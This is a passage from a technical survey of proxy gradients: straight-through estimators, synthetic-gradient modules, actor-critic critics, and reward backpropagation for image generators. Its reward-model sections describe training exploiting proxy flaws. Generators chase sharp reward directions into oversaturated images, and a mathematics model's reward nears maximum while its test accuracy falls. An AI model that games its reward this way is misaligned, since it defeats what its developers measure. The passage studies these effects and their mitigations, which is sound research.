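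Training started at good solutions, and the identity gradient still pushed the network away from them. Yin and colleagues explain that the gradient does not vanish there, as in their small network. No proof covers ResNet-20, but a training loss that rises steadily at such a tiny learning rate is hard to explain in any other way.

### A slope of −3 where the true slope is +3

In the small network of Yin and colleagues, the substitute gradient never opposes the true one. *AAC* (Le and Ngo, 2026) shows that this does not hold in general, with a counterexample from route planning. A route-planning program can store the distance from every place on a map to a few landmarks. For any landmark, the difference between its distances to u and t is a lower bound on the length of the trip from u to t, and a higher bound usually makes the search for the shortest route faster. The goal of training is therefore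 to choose landmarks that give high bounds.

In the example, u and t are 2 apart. Landmark 1 is 3 from u and 1 from t, so the difference is 2 and the bound is exact. Landmark 2 is 1 from u and 2 from t, so the difference is −1 and the bound is 1. To make the choice trainable, the program gives landmark 1 a weight p and landmark 2 a weight 1 − p. The mixed difference is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and the bound is its absolute value, |3p − 1|.

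At p = 0.4 the mixed difference is 0.2, so the bound has a slope of +3 and training should raise p. The straight-through estimator does the following instead:

1. In the forward pass it picks the landmark with the larger weight. This is landmark 2, with a difference of −1.
2. In the backward pass it takes the slope of the absolute value at −1, which is −1.
3. It multiplies this by the slope of the mixed difference, which is 3, and gets −3.

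The sign comes from one point and the size from another. An update that should increase the bound lowers p, and repeated updates take p to 0, which has the worse landmark. Following the true slope from 0.4 would have taken p to 1. The updates go in the wrong direction only between p = 1/3 and p = 1/2. Below 1/3 the true slope is also −3, so even exact gradients would lead to the worse landmark.

Le and Ngo show that the estimator does not follow the slope of any continuous function that assigns both landmarks, p = 0 and p = 1, their correct bounds. The estimator returns −3 for every p below 1/2 and +3 for every p above it. A continuous function with these slopes must be 3|p − 1/2| plus a constant. It falls by 1.5 and then rises by 1.5, so it has the same value at both landmarks, but the correct bounds are 1 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1.

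The example leaves out the random noise that Le and Ngo add in practice, which makes the program sometimes try the landmark with the smaller weight. Even with noise, their straight-through selector did poorly. Over 19 combinations of map and memory limit, its bounds averaged 95.1% of those from a greedy method that adds one landmark at a time. A standard rule that spreads the landmarks out and ignores which trips people make averaged 98.75% of the greedy method's bounds. The straight-through selector could have represented that rule's choice of landmarks, so it fell short because of its training. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from false slopes, because the methods also differ in other ways.

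### What theory added in 2025 and 2026

Yin and colleagues assume unlimited data and full-precision weights. Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025), in *Beyond Discreteness*, drop both assumptions. Their network has n first-layer weights that can only be +1/√n or −1/√n, and it learns from N examples. As is usual for such networks, the program keeps a hidden full-precision copy of each weight, uses only its sign in the forward pass, and applies the updates to the hidden copy. With enough data, the straight-through gradient is close to a multiple of w − w*, so each hidden copy with the wrong sign drifts towards the correct sign. Limited data adds an error of about n/√N relative to this drift, so N must be large compared with n² for the drift to dominate.

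With that much data, each weight is at its correct value for most of training, so averaging the weights over the whole run and rounding gives exactly w*. For the individual updates, Jeong and colleagues prove only that training returns to w* repeatedly, and their proof needs on the order of n⁴ examples. Ignoring constants, n = 100 means 10,000 examples for the average and 100 million for the individual updates.

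If the labels contain noise, training can also leave w* repeatedly. At w* the network's only remaining errors come from the label noise, but multiplying them by the inputs still produces a nonzero update. The hidden copies drift until one changes sign, and later updates bring it back. A developer who keeps the last version may therefore get one that is away from w*. Jeong and colleagues see a benefit in this continued movement, because if small updates were applied directly to the rounded weights, rounding would erase every update and the weights would never change. Their proofs require normally distributed inputs. In their experiments the method failed on other kinds of data, and normalising the data improved its performance.

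Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, track the error during training. For a linear model with a very large number of inputs, the random course of training approaches a predictable curve. The error plateaus, drops sharply and then levels off, at a lower value when more bits are used. With 3 bits, limiting the weights to between −0.25 and 0.25 slowed training and raised the final error.

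Their formula for the floor shows another wrong stopping point. Suppose the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, and the ideal weight lies a fraction r of the way from one to the next. With a very small learning rate, rounding the weights adds an error proportional to Δ²r(1 − r), because the weights split between the two neighbouring values in the proportion that makes their average equal the ideal weight. In the simplest case, where all ideal weights are equal, r = 0.25 gives 0.1875Δ². Putting every weight at the nearer value would give 0.0625Δ², a third as much. More training will not close this gap, but halving Δ divides the added error by 4 if r stays the same.

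Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies how well the trained network does on new data and finds a case where the identity estimator gives a true gradient. The network has two layers, with step neurons and a fixed output layer. Training starts with all other weights at zero and uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the network is right by a set margin. If the network is wide enough, every neuron's weights remain a multiple of one shared vector u. The updates are then exactly those of subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on the loss max(0, −y u·x), where x is an input and y is its correct answer, +1 or −1.

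This loss is convex, so standard theory applies. If some straight boundary separates the two classes with margin γ and no input is longer than R, one pass over n examples gives an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n) for a version of the network picked at random from the run. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%. However, the network can only draw a straight boundary, as a perceptron does. The result doesn't contradict the failures that Yin and colleagues found, because both layers learn in their network.

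### Why the method still works in practice

Most practitioners judge the estimator by results. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which uses it to fit simulations of random reactions, argues that a gradient need not be unbiased as long as it provides "a useful descent direction". That is reasonable for most of a training run, but the ResNet-20 restarts show that it is not enough near the end. The estimator is also easy to use. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), a pair of add-ons for two popular programming libraries, lets a developer apply it by wrapping a function in a single command.

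Straight-through estimators are mainly used to shrink large models. Developers often train a model at full precision, then round its weights to a few bits to save memory. Rounding to around 4 bits can ruin the model, but continuing to train with the rounding in the forward pass often repairs it. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, attribute the repair to the bias of the straight-through gradient, which explains the estimator's use here better than convenience does. They picture the loss as a valley with a nearly flat floor and steep walls. Full-precision training ends somewhere on the floor, and rounding can move the model onto a wall.

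A simplified version of one of their examples has a single weight y. The loss is zero when y is between −0.4 and 0.4, and 5(|y| − 0.4)² otherwise. Full-precision training has stopped at y = 0.3, and the nearest allowed values on either side are −0.3 and 0.7. Rounding moves y to 0.7, where the loss is 0.45. More full-precision training wouldn't help, because the slope at 0.3 is zero. The straight-through estimator takes the slope at the rounded value, which is 3, and applies it to a hidden full-precision copy of the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the copy moves from 0.3 to 0.18 in four updates. It now rounds to −0.3, where both the loss and the slope are zero, so training stops.

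Li and colleagues prove that such recovery takes a finite number of updates if the valley has this shape and the allowed values fit it well enough. Their experiments on vision and language models agree with the predicted pattern. But they measured the shape of real losses along only a few directions, so it is still an open question whether large models meet all the assumptions.

Another practical advantage is that developers can see failures, because every forward pass computes the evaluator's own loss. When the identity estimator drove ResNet-20 away from a good solution, the training loss went up. A developer who sees this can switch to a better substitute slope, return to an earlier checkpoint, or also use measured values of the loss, as *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) does.

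## Synthetic gradients: false stopping points created by a learned predictor

With synthetic gradients, the evaluator is still the network's own loss, but the proxy is a predictor that learns while the network trains, not a fixed rule. If the predictor is too simple, both it and the network can stop changing while the loss is still far from its minimum.

*Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2016) proposed synthetic gradients so that layers need not wait for each other. Normally a layer cannot update until all later layers have run and the error has propagated back through them, which is awkward if the layers are on different machines.

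Their solution attaches a small module to the layer. Let h be the layer's outputs, or *activations*, and let g = ∂L/∂h be the true error gradient, which gives the slope of the loss L for each activation. The module takes h, and optionally the right answer y, and immediately returns a prediction ĝ. The layer then updates its parameters θ by the usual chain rule, with ĝ in place of g:

θ ← θ − η ĝ ∂h/∂θ

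When the true gradient arrives, the module takes its own gradient step to reduce ‖ĝ − g‖². It starts by predicting zero, so the weights of the layers below it don't change at first.

If every layer has a module, only the top module is trained on the true gradient of the loss. Each of the others is trained to match the synthetic gradient from one layer up, backpropagated through that single layer. Training on another module's prediction in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

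Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can also use synthetic gradients. The program backpropagates through a few steps and adds a predicted gradient for all later steps. In one task, a network had to repeat a sequence several times. With backpropagation through only 3 steps, it managed tasks of up to 5 steps without synthetic gradients and up to 33 with them.

The table gives the test error, in percent, of networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and have a module between every pair of layers.

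| Layers | No gradient between layers | Backpropagation | Synthetic | Synthetic, module sees y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

A module that isn't given the label y can only predict the average gradient over the possible labels, and the error then grows with depth. Giving it y removes the problem here but helps less on the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, where the six-layer networks had errors of 42.0% with backpropagation, 49.7% with synthetic gradients, and 46.8% with synthetic gradients when the module was given y.

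The predictions didn't have to be accurate. In digit networks with a single module, the cosine similarity between the predicted and true gradients averaged only slightly above zero.

### Which stationary points survive

In *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) examined whether a network with one synthetic-gradient module can stop training at the same points as a network without it. Training stops only when three quantities are zero: the true gradient for the layers above the module, the synthetic gradient ĝ ∂h/∂θ for the layers below it, and the gradient of the module's own prediction error.

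A stationary point of the original loss remains stationary under synthetic gradients if some setting of the module gives the true g for every training example at that point. With that setting, the module's error is zero and the layers below receive their true gradient, which is also zero. The module needs to be exact only at this point.

A synthetic gradient module can easily preserve a stationary point where the loss is zero, because the true gradient g is then zero for every example and even a very simple module can output zero. At other stationary points this can be harder, because the gradients of individual examples may be nonzero and cancel only when summed in the parameter update. A module that cannot represent these gradients may remove the stationary point.

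It may also create a new one. Czarnecki and colleagues show this with four data points, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model that outputs ax + b. The loss is the sum of the absolute outputs:

L(a, b) = |−2a + b| + |−a + b| + |a + b| + |2a + b|

The loss has its only minimum, 0, at a = b = 0. The true gradient at each output is 1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. The simplest possible module produces one number, c, for all four points. The best c under squared error is the average of the four true gradients.

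The synthetic gradient for b is 4c. For a it is c(−2 − 1 + 1 + 2), which is zero whatever c is, so a never moves. Suppose training starts at a = 1 and b = 2.9, with a step size of 0.1, and refits c before each update:

1. All four outputs are positive, so c = 1 and each update lowers b by 0.4. Three updates take b to 1.7.
2. One output is now negative, so c = ½ and each update lowers b by 0.2. Four more updates take b to 0.9.
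3. Two outputs are now negative and two are positive, so c = 0 and training stops.

The loss has fallen from 11.6 to 6 and won't fall further. The same happens at b = 0, the case that Czarnecki and colleagues describe. The predicted gradient is then zero for every a, so training can stop at a = 1 with a loss of 6.

The true slope in a at this point is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, so exact gradient descent would lower a. The gradient bias is −6, equal in magnitude to the true gradient, which violates the relative-bias condition.

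Training the module for longer would not help, since 0 is already the best single number. A slightly richer module that can output Ah + C, where h is the model's output, would help. At a = 1 and b = 0 the best fit is 0.6h, which gives 0.6 at h = 1 and 1.2 at h = 2, although the true gradient is 1 at both. This module is wrong on every example, yet its synthetic gradient for a is 0.6 × (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 6, which is exactly right. The parameter update is correct when the errors cancel in it, and the module's average prediction error does not measure whether they do.

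### The error must shrink with the gradient

Czarnecki and colleagues also give a condition under which training does reach a stationary point of the original loss. Let ε be the largest error in the module's prediction, and let K be an upper limit on the size of ∂h/∂θ. The error in the parameter gradient is then at most εK. Training converges if, at every update,

εK ≤ r‖∂L/∂θ‖, for some fixed r below 1

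This *tracking condition* amounts to a relative bias of m = r² and no additive bias. With r = ⅓ and K = 10, the prediction error can be at most 0.01 when the true gradient has length 0.3, and at most 0.0001 when the gradient has shrunk to 0.003.

So the module must become more accurate as training proceeds, but in experiments it tends to become less accurate. Czarnecki and colleagues compared the loss implied by a linear module's predictions with the true loss of a deep network. The two matched well early on but less well towards the end, and the match worsened markedly once the true loss was around 0.001. In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) saw the same trend in a small transformer. The cosine between predicted and true gradients fell from about 0.99 at the start to between 0.2 and 0.5 once the loss had converged. Some of this drop probably comes from noise rather than bias, because late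 gradients are noisier and no module can predict noise.

Logistic regression shows how the wrong kind of module can stop training before it reaches the optimum. The classifier gives the answer "1" a probability of σ(p), where p is a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of its loss with respect to p is σ(p) − y, where y is the true label. If a straight boundary separates the two classes, training makes the classifier ever more confident, and σ(p) approaches a step from 0 to 1, which a linear module cannot fit. On separable data, the final loss was 0.038 above the optimum with 2 inputs and 0.086 above it with 100. With random labels, where the classifier can't become as confident, the gap was at most 0.00003. Linear regression had almost no gap on any dataset, because the gradient of its squared error is linear. Czarnecki and colleagues recommend building σ into the module when the loss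 is logistic.

They also point out that developers rarely train until the gradient is exactly zero, so a small prediction error may be harmless. This is a fair defence if the developer is satisfied with a loss above the level at which the module starts to fail, but it doesn't help with false stopping points like the one at a = 1, where the loss is still high.

### Where training does converge

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with a linear module, training reaches the best solution from any starting point if a search sets the module's step size at each update and the model's own steps are small enough. The proof adds the model's error to the module's error and shows that the sum always falls.

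The result extends to linear networks with several layers, but there the proof shows convergence only to a stationary point. In that proof, the network's weights stay fixed whenever the module's error is too large compared with the true gradient, and updates resume once the error is small enough. A developer could not easily use this rule, because checking it requires the true gradient that the method is meant to avoid waiting for.

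No such proof covers nonlinear networks, but in experiments on handwritten digits, networks of up to 50 hidden layers trained successfully with one module in the middle. Some seemed to learn faster than with backpropagation. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the simpler loss implied by a linear module makes the lower layers' task easier.

The networks reached similar accuracy but represented the digits differently. In a 20-layer network trained by backpropagation, the representation hardly changed after layer 9. With a module between every pair of layers, the representation kept changing up to the last layer.

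Synthetic gradients can speed up each update yet take longer to reach a given accuracy. *Benchmarking Decoupled Neural Interfaces with Synthetic Gradients* (Bisong, 2017) reports that a four-layer digit network trained about three times as fast with synthetic gradients as with backpropagation, taking 2,497 seconds instead of 7,290 for the same number of updates. Its accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 97.6% for backpropagation. However, a shorter backpropagation run in the same benchmark reached 97.8% in 823 seconds.

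### Retraining the proxy or freezing it

The four-point example also shows why retraining a proxy helps. Suppose the developer freezes c at 1, its correct value at the start. Every update then lowers b by 0.4. The loss falls to 6 as before, but then rises, reaching 20.4 after 20 updates, well above its starting value. Retraining c prevents this rise, but not the false stop.

A retrained proxy can also be much simpler than the loss it replaces, because it only has to fit that loss near the network's current state. A linear module, for example, implies a loss that is quadratic in h, which would fit poorly over a whole training run. Czarnecki and colleagues found that networks trained with retrained linear modules could even memorise random labels.

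How often the proxy needs refreshing depends on how fast the system changes. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, measured this for a language model with 124 million parameters. Their predictor is the model's own backward pass, run in low precision on an old copy of the parameters, rather than a learned module. At a normal learning rate, the predictions explained 98.8% of the variation in the true gradients when the copy was fresh, 79.4% when 8 updates old and 48.4% at 100 updates. At the low learning rate used for fine-tuning, they still explained 96.9% at 100 updates.

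*FSL-SAGE* (Nair, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses periodic refitting to train a network that is too large for its users' devices. Each device trains the first few layers on its own data, and a server trains the rest. A small model on each device predicts the gradients that the server would send back, and the server periodically refits this model to the real gradients. If the small models can learn to predict these gradients well enough, the method converges at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds of communication, the same as standard methods in which each device trains the whole network. The server can stop refitting partway through training, which reduces communication but lowers the final accuracy.

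Updating a reward model during training can also help. *Cooper* (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems. With a frozen reward model, the language model's test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the language model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

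Retraining on bootstrapped targets is riskier because they carry information from the evaluator only indirectly. Jaderberg and colleagues were surprised that errors did not build up from layer to layer, but they did build up in Howell's transformer. It reached 96% to 99.6% accuracy with two layers but failed with more than a few, unless each stage also had its own loss, which supplied an exact gradient. With these local losses, Howell could remove the gradient predictors and still match backpropagation on the classification task.

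Refreshing the proxy doesn't remove errors built into it, either. Low-precision arithmetic distorts even the fresh predictions of Ciosek and colleagues. Over 10,000 updates, training directly on these predictions kept the loss 0.04 to 0.10 higher than training on exact gradients did. A later section describes how they used a few exact gradients to remove this bias.

A retrained proxy is also harder to analyse. With a frozen proxy that gives a score, a developer can look for the stationary points of one fixed function. A retrained proxy's stopping points depend on the system and the proxy together, and a developer can't find them from either the true loss or the module's prediction error alone. At a = 1 in the example, the module is fully trained and the synthetic gradient is zero, so a developer monitoring only these two things would conclude that training had succeeded.

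### Where the method stands

Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026) write in *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* that synthetic gradients have "gradually fallen out of favor". Earlier work generally found that they do not match backpropagation when exact gradients are available. They remain useful when exact gradients take a lot of time or resources to get, as in *FSL-SAGE* and in recurrent networks. For these networks, *BP(λ)* (Pemberton and Costa, 2024) studies better ways to train the predictor, based on reinforcement learning methods for estimating future rewards.

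Zhang and colleagues argue that synthetic gradients can even beat backpropagation when the training signal is noisy. A predictor learns from many past examples, which averages out some of the noise. For an average over n samples, the expected squared error of a gradient estimate is

variance/n + (bias)²

Suppose backpropagation's gradient estimates have a variance of 100 and no bias, while the predictor's have a variance of 20 and a squared bias of 1. Averaged over 10 samples, the mean squared error is 10 for backpropagation and 3 for the predictor, so the predictor is better. The errors are equal at 80 samples, and at 1,000 they are 0.1 for backpropagation and 1.02 for the predictor.

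The advantage also requires each part of the network to see enough information to predict its own average gradient. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on sparse networks, where each neuron receives input from only a few others. In one task, the network guessed a handwritten digit and received a reward for a correct guess, but the program flipped the reward 40% of the time. A mixture of synthetic and backpropagated gradients learned from fewer samples than backpropagation alone. The mixture also helped in two maze tasks when each update used few trials. Zhang and colleagues present these small experiments as a proof of concept.

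## Accurate scores with inaccurate slopes

Unlike a synthetic-gradient module, most reward models learn only to predict scores, so their slopes can be badly wrong even when their scores are nearly perfect.

Suppose an output is a single number x, the evaluator's score for it is r(x), and the proxy adds a fine ripple:

r̂(x) = r(x) + ε sin(x/ε²)

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the score error is at most ε. Differentiating multiplies the ripple by 1/ε²:

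r̂′(x) = r′(x) + (1/ε) cos(x/ε²)

The slope error therefore reaches 1/ε, which grows as ε shrinks and the scores become more accurate. With ε = 0.01, the scores are off by at most 0.01 and the slopes by up to 100.

Suppose r(x) = −x²/2, so the best output is 0, and training starts at x = 0.5. The true slope there is −0.5, but the proxy's slope nearby varies between about −100 and 100. The ripple has a peak every 0.0006, so gradient ascent with tiny steps climbs the nearest peak and stops almost where it started. With a step size of 0.01, a single update can move x by about 1 in either direction.

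Testing the proxy on held-out scores would not reveal its inaccurate slopes. It correctly ranks any two outputs whose true scores differ by more than 0.02, so its measured accuracy would be close to perfect. High accuracy on held-out scores is therefore not enough to show that a model is suitable for pathwise gradients.

Accurate scores limit the slope error if the error curve is smooth. If the curve's slope changes by at most G per unit of x, a score error of at most δ everywhere keeps the slope error to at most √(2δG). For δ = 0.01 and G = 1, that is 0.14. In the ripple example, G is a million. Real tests also check scores at only finitely many points. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2024) shows two curves that pass exactly through the same sample points of a bell-shaped function, but whose slopes there can differ from each other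 and from the true slopes.

### Critics in reinforcement learning

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in simulated robots. A policy network, the *actor*, maps a state s, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds, to an action a, such as a list of motor forces. A second network, the *critic*, takes s and a and returns Q̂(s, a), a prediction of the total future reward. In this total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number just below 1. The critic is the proxy, and the reward the robot actually collects is the evaluator.

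In 2014, David Silver and colleagues derived the *deterministic policy gradient*, for actors that always choose the same action in the same state. Up to a constant factor, it is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇π_θ(s) ∇ₐQ(s, a) ], with a = π_θ(s)

where Q is the true future reward and ∇ₐQ, the *action-gradient*, lists its slope for each component of the action. To use the formula, the program takes states from past experience and computes the actor's action in each. It then backpropagates from the critic's output to the action, and from there into the actor's parameters. Nobody knows the true Q, so algorithms such as DDPG, a widely used deep-learning version, put Q̂ in its place. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) accordingly calls the result a biased estimate.

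The critic usually learns by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares Q̂(s, a) with the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next state and action. This comparison uses only the critic's values, while the actor's update uses only its slopes. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (D'Oro and Jaśkowski, 2020) proves that the error in the policy gradient is at most L/(1 − γ) times the average error in the critic's action-gradient, where L limits how strongly the actor's actions respond to its parameters. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 100L. The bound does not include the error in the critic's values.

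D'Oro and Jaśkowski also measured the slopes on a simulated pendulum, where a differentiable simulator gave them the true action-gradients. With the actor held fixed, a critic trained by temporal differences failed completely to predict these gradients. They found it surprising that such critics can still produce reasonably good actors. As with straight-through estimators, a roughly correct direction may be enough for most of training.

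Silver and colleagues also gave conditions under which a learned critic causes no error. A *compatible critic* must meet two of them:

- Its action-gradient at the actor's own action has the form ∇π_θ(s)ᵀω, where ω is a list with one number per actor parameter.
- ω minimises the mean squared error of the action-gradient, not of the value.

At that minimum, the derivative of the squared error with respect to ω is zero, which gives

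E[ ∇π_θ(s) (∇ₐQ̂ − ∇ₐQ) ] = 0

The left side equals the error in the policy gradient. The gradient can therefore be correct even if the critic is wrong in every state, as long as the critic's errors cancel in the update, as in the four-point example with synthetic gradients. Deep networks generally do not have the required form, so the guarantee does not cover modern critics.

### How the actor makes the critic overestimate

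An actor that climbs the critic's slopes tends to end up where the critic is too optimistic. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove this by comparing two small updates of equal length. One follows the critic's slope and produces the actor π_critic. The other follows the true slope and produces π_true. If the critic does not underestimate π_true on average, then

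Q̂(π_critic) ≥ Q̂(π_true) ≥ Q(π_true) ≥ Q(π_critic)

so the critic overestimates the actor that training actually produces. The excess then enters the critic's next training targets, because these contain its own predictions for the actor's actions. Actions that the critic overrates become more likely, and the error can grow.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that the critic clearly overestimated values when they trained DDPG on two simulated walking robots. In another experiment, they varied how quickly the critic's training targets followed its latest predictions. The value estimates settled at similar levels at every speed when the actor was fixed, but fast-moving targets made them diverge when the actor was also learning.

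Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller prediction in the training targets. It updates the actor half as often as the critics. It also adds random noise to the action in each target, because a deterministic actor can overfit to "narrow peaks in the value estimate". Removing the smaller-prediction rule lowered the average return from 4,185 to 850 on the four-legged Ant and from 3,305 to 1,837 on the one-legged Hopper, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. Removing the noise lowered Hopper's return to 2,393 and hardly changed Ant's. TD3 makes the critic less optimistic and smoother, but its actor still follows the critic's derivative.

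### Train the slopes, or avoid them

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method, MAGE, trains the critic's slopes by reducing the action-gradient of the temporal-difference error. That gradient depends on how the action changes the next state, so MAGE also learns a differentiable model of the robot's dynamics and backpropagates through it. Minimising the slope error alone led to degenerate solutions, so MAGE adds the ordinary value error with a weight of 0.2.

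In the pendulum test, MAGE's critic gradually learned accurate action-gradients. Over the first 100,000 steps of interaction, MAGE learned at least as fast as three other methods on every task. MAGE takes about twice as long to train as a comparable method, and any error in the dynamics model becomes an error in the slopes the critic learns. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) extends the idea to critics that predict a distribution of future rewards.

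Saglam and Kalogerias leave the critic's training alone and avoid its derivative. Their method evaluates the critic at the actor's action a and at a nearby action a + μu, where u is a random vector from a standard normal distribution and μ sets the distance. It estimates the slope as the average of

u × (Q̂(s, a + μu) − Q̂(s, a))/μ

They prove that the resulting error in the policy gradient is at most a constant times e/μ + Gμ, where e is the critic's typical value error at the nearby actions and G bounds how fast the true slope can change. With e = 0.01 and G = 1, the sum is 0.2 at μ = 0.1 but about 10 at μ = 0.001. When μ is very small, the estimate approaches the critic's own derivative, so the problem returns. Performance in their preliminary runs also got worse as μ fell below 0.1.

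The method had the highest final reward on five of six robot tasks, and the lead was statistically significant on three. On Ant it reached 5,285, compared with 4,225 for TD3. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the gains to the gradient calculation alone, but they also list a learning rate for their actor that is one sixth of TD3's. The method needs accurate values. When they delayed the rewards or added noise to them, it learned noticeably more slowly, though it still reached higher rewards over time.

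Avoiding the derivative can also discard useful information. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) builds the random spread into the critic's training targets as well. Its motivating example is a toy task that rewards only actions very close to 0.5, where DDPG's critic learned an irregular surface with unstable slopes. On seven robot tasks with rewards converted into discrete steps, the method beat DDPG on six. With the original, smoother rewards, it lost on five of the seven, and its return on HalfCheetah was 189, compared with 4,276 for DDPG. A pathwise gradient is useful when the critic's slopes are good, so it helps to check them.

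*FlowDPG* (2026), a method for training real robots, includes a check of this kind. The check takes actions from a policy that never trained on the critic and measures how closely each action's departure from the policy's average aligns with the critic's gradient. It then compares this alignment with the robot's progress on the task. A critic can also be corrected during training, because an action it overrates may fail visibly when the robot tries it, for example by breaking an eggshell. Image generators usually train against a frozen reward model, so the model's errors remain however bad the images get.

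### What happens to images

A reward model's slope can be wrong in far more directions for an image than for a robot's action. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel consists of 786,432 numbers. If the reward has a slope of only 0.0001 for each number, moving every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 0.8, though the image may look almost the same. *Adversarial examples* fool image classifiers in the same way. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that generators trained by reward backpropagation similarly exploit directions in which a reward model's score rises steeply.

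The damage is often easy to see. Typical exploits include extreme colour saturation and visual noise. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes images that collapse into a few styles, colours or templates that the reward model scores highly. Under automatic checks of the image's content, backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns, and attributes them to applying the same reward at every denoising step. *MIRA* (2025) reports high-contrast, oversaturated images even after optimising only the random noise that a frozen generator starts from.

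Kim and Sim tested whether sharp reward regions are associated with worse images. They defined sharpness as how far the reward can fall within a small distance ρ of an image, averaged over images. They then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by backpropagation through HPSv2, a reward model that predicts which images people prefer. As sharpness rose during training, preference as measured by PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall (correlations of −0.802 and −0.669, respectively).

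PickScore and ImageReward are reward models trained on human choices, so these correlations do not come from people rating the images. Sharpness and the scores also both changed during training, so the correlations would look much the same if longer training caused both changes and sharpness itself did no harm.

### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim's remedy replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward nearby. Suppose a false peak adds 5 to the reward but is only 0.002 wide. Every point on the peak is within 0.01 of a point off it, so the lowest reward within 0.01 doesn't include the added 5, whereas a broad peak keeps most of its height.

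Searching for the true worst case would be slow, so each update uses a shortcut:

1. Generate an image and find the reward's gradient with respect to its pixels.
2. Plan a shift of length 0.01 in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Shift the generator's parameters by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and generate the image again.
4. Add the planned shift to the new image and compute the reward's gradient there.
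5. Apply this gradient to the original, unshifted parameters.

The shortcut does not require retraining the reward model, but it cannot remove every kind of sharpness. In the ripple example, a step of 0.01 lands about 16 ripples away, where the slopes are just as steep.

The table shows results on DrawBench, a set of test prompts, for two existing backpropagation methods with and without flattening. HPSv2.1 is a version of the reward used in training.

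| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |

Without flattening, both methods raised the training reward and slightly lowered PickScore. With it, all three scores rose above those of the untrained generator. The training reward rose too, which is odd because flattening is meant to restrain optimization of that reward. Flattening may therefore also make training more effective, which could explain some of the gain in the other scores. On the larger generator Stable Diffusion 3, PickScore gained at most 0.2. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human raters, but they consider it too small to be conclusive.

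### Restraint where reward models disagree

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) looks for untrustworthy scores instead of sharp slopes. It trains with GRPO, which uses only scores. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy, then does the same with two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. The image's uncertainty is the proxy's share minus the average of the other two. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but 20% and 30% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

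GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of them. It periodically resets the penalty's reference policy to the current policy so that the penalty does not limit further progress. It also gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

He and colleagues tested it on two proxies. OCR measures how accurately the image shows requested text, and GenEval checks the number, position and attributes of objects. HPSv3, a newer model of human preference, was not used in training.

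| Training | OCR | HPSv3 after OCR training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO almost matched the proxy scores of unrestrained training and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. After GenEval training, however, its images had lower HPSv3 scores than the original generator's. Without the extra weight for diversity, the HPSv3 score after GenEval training was only 8.61, so selective penalties alone did not solve the problem. He et al. also report results on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but HPSv3 is a fairer test because GARDO uses the other two to decide which images to penalise.

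### What using only scores avoids

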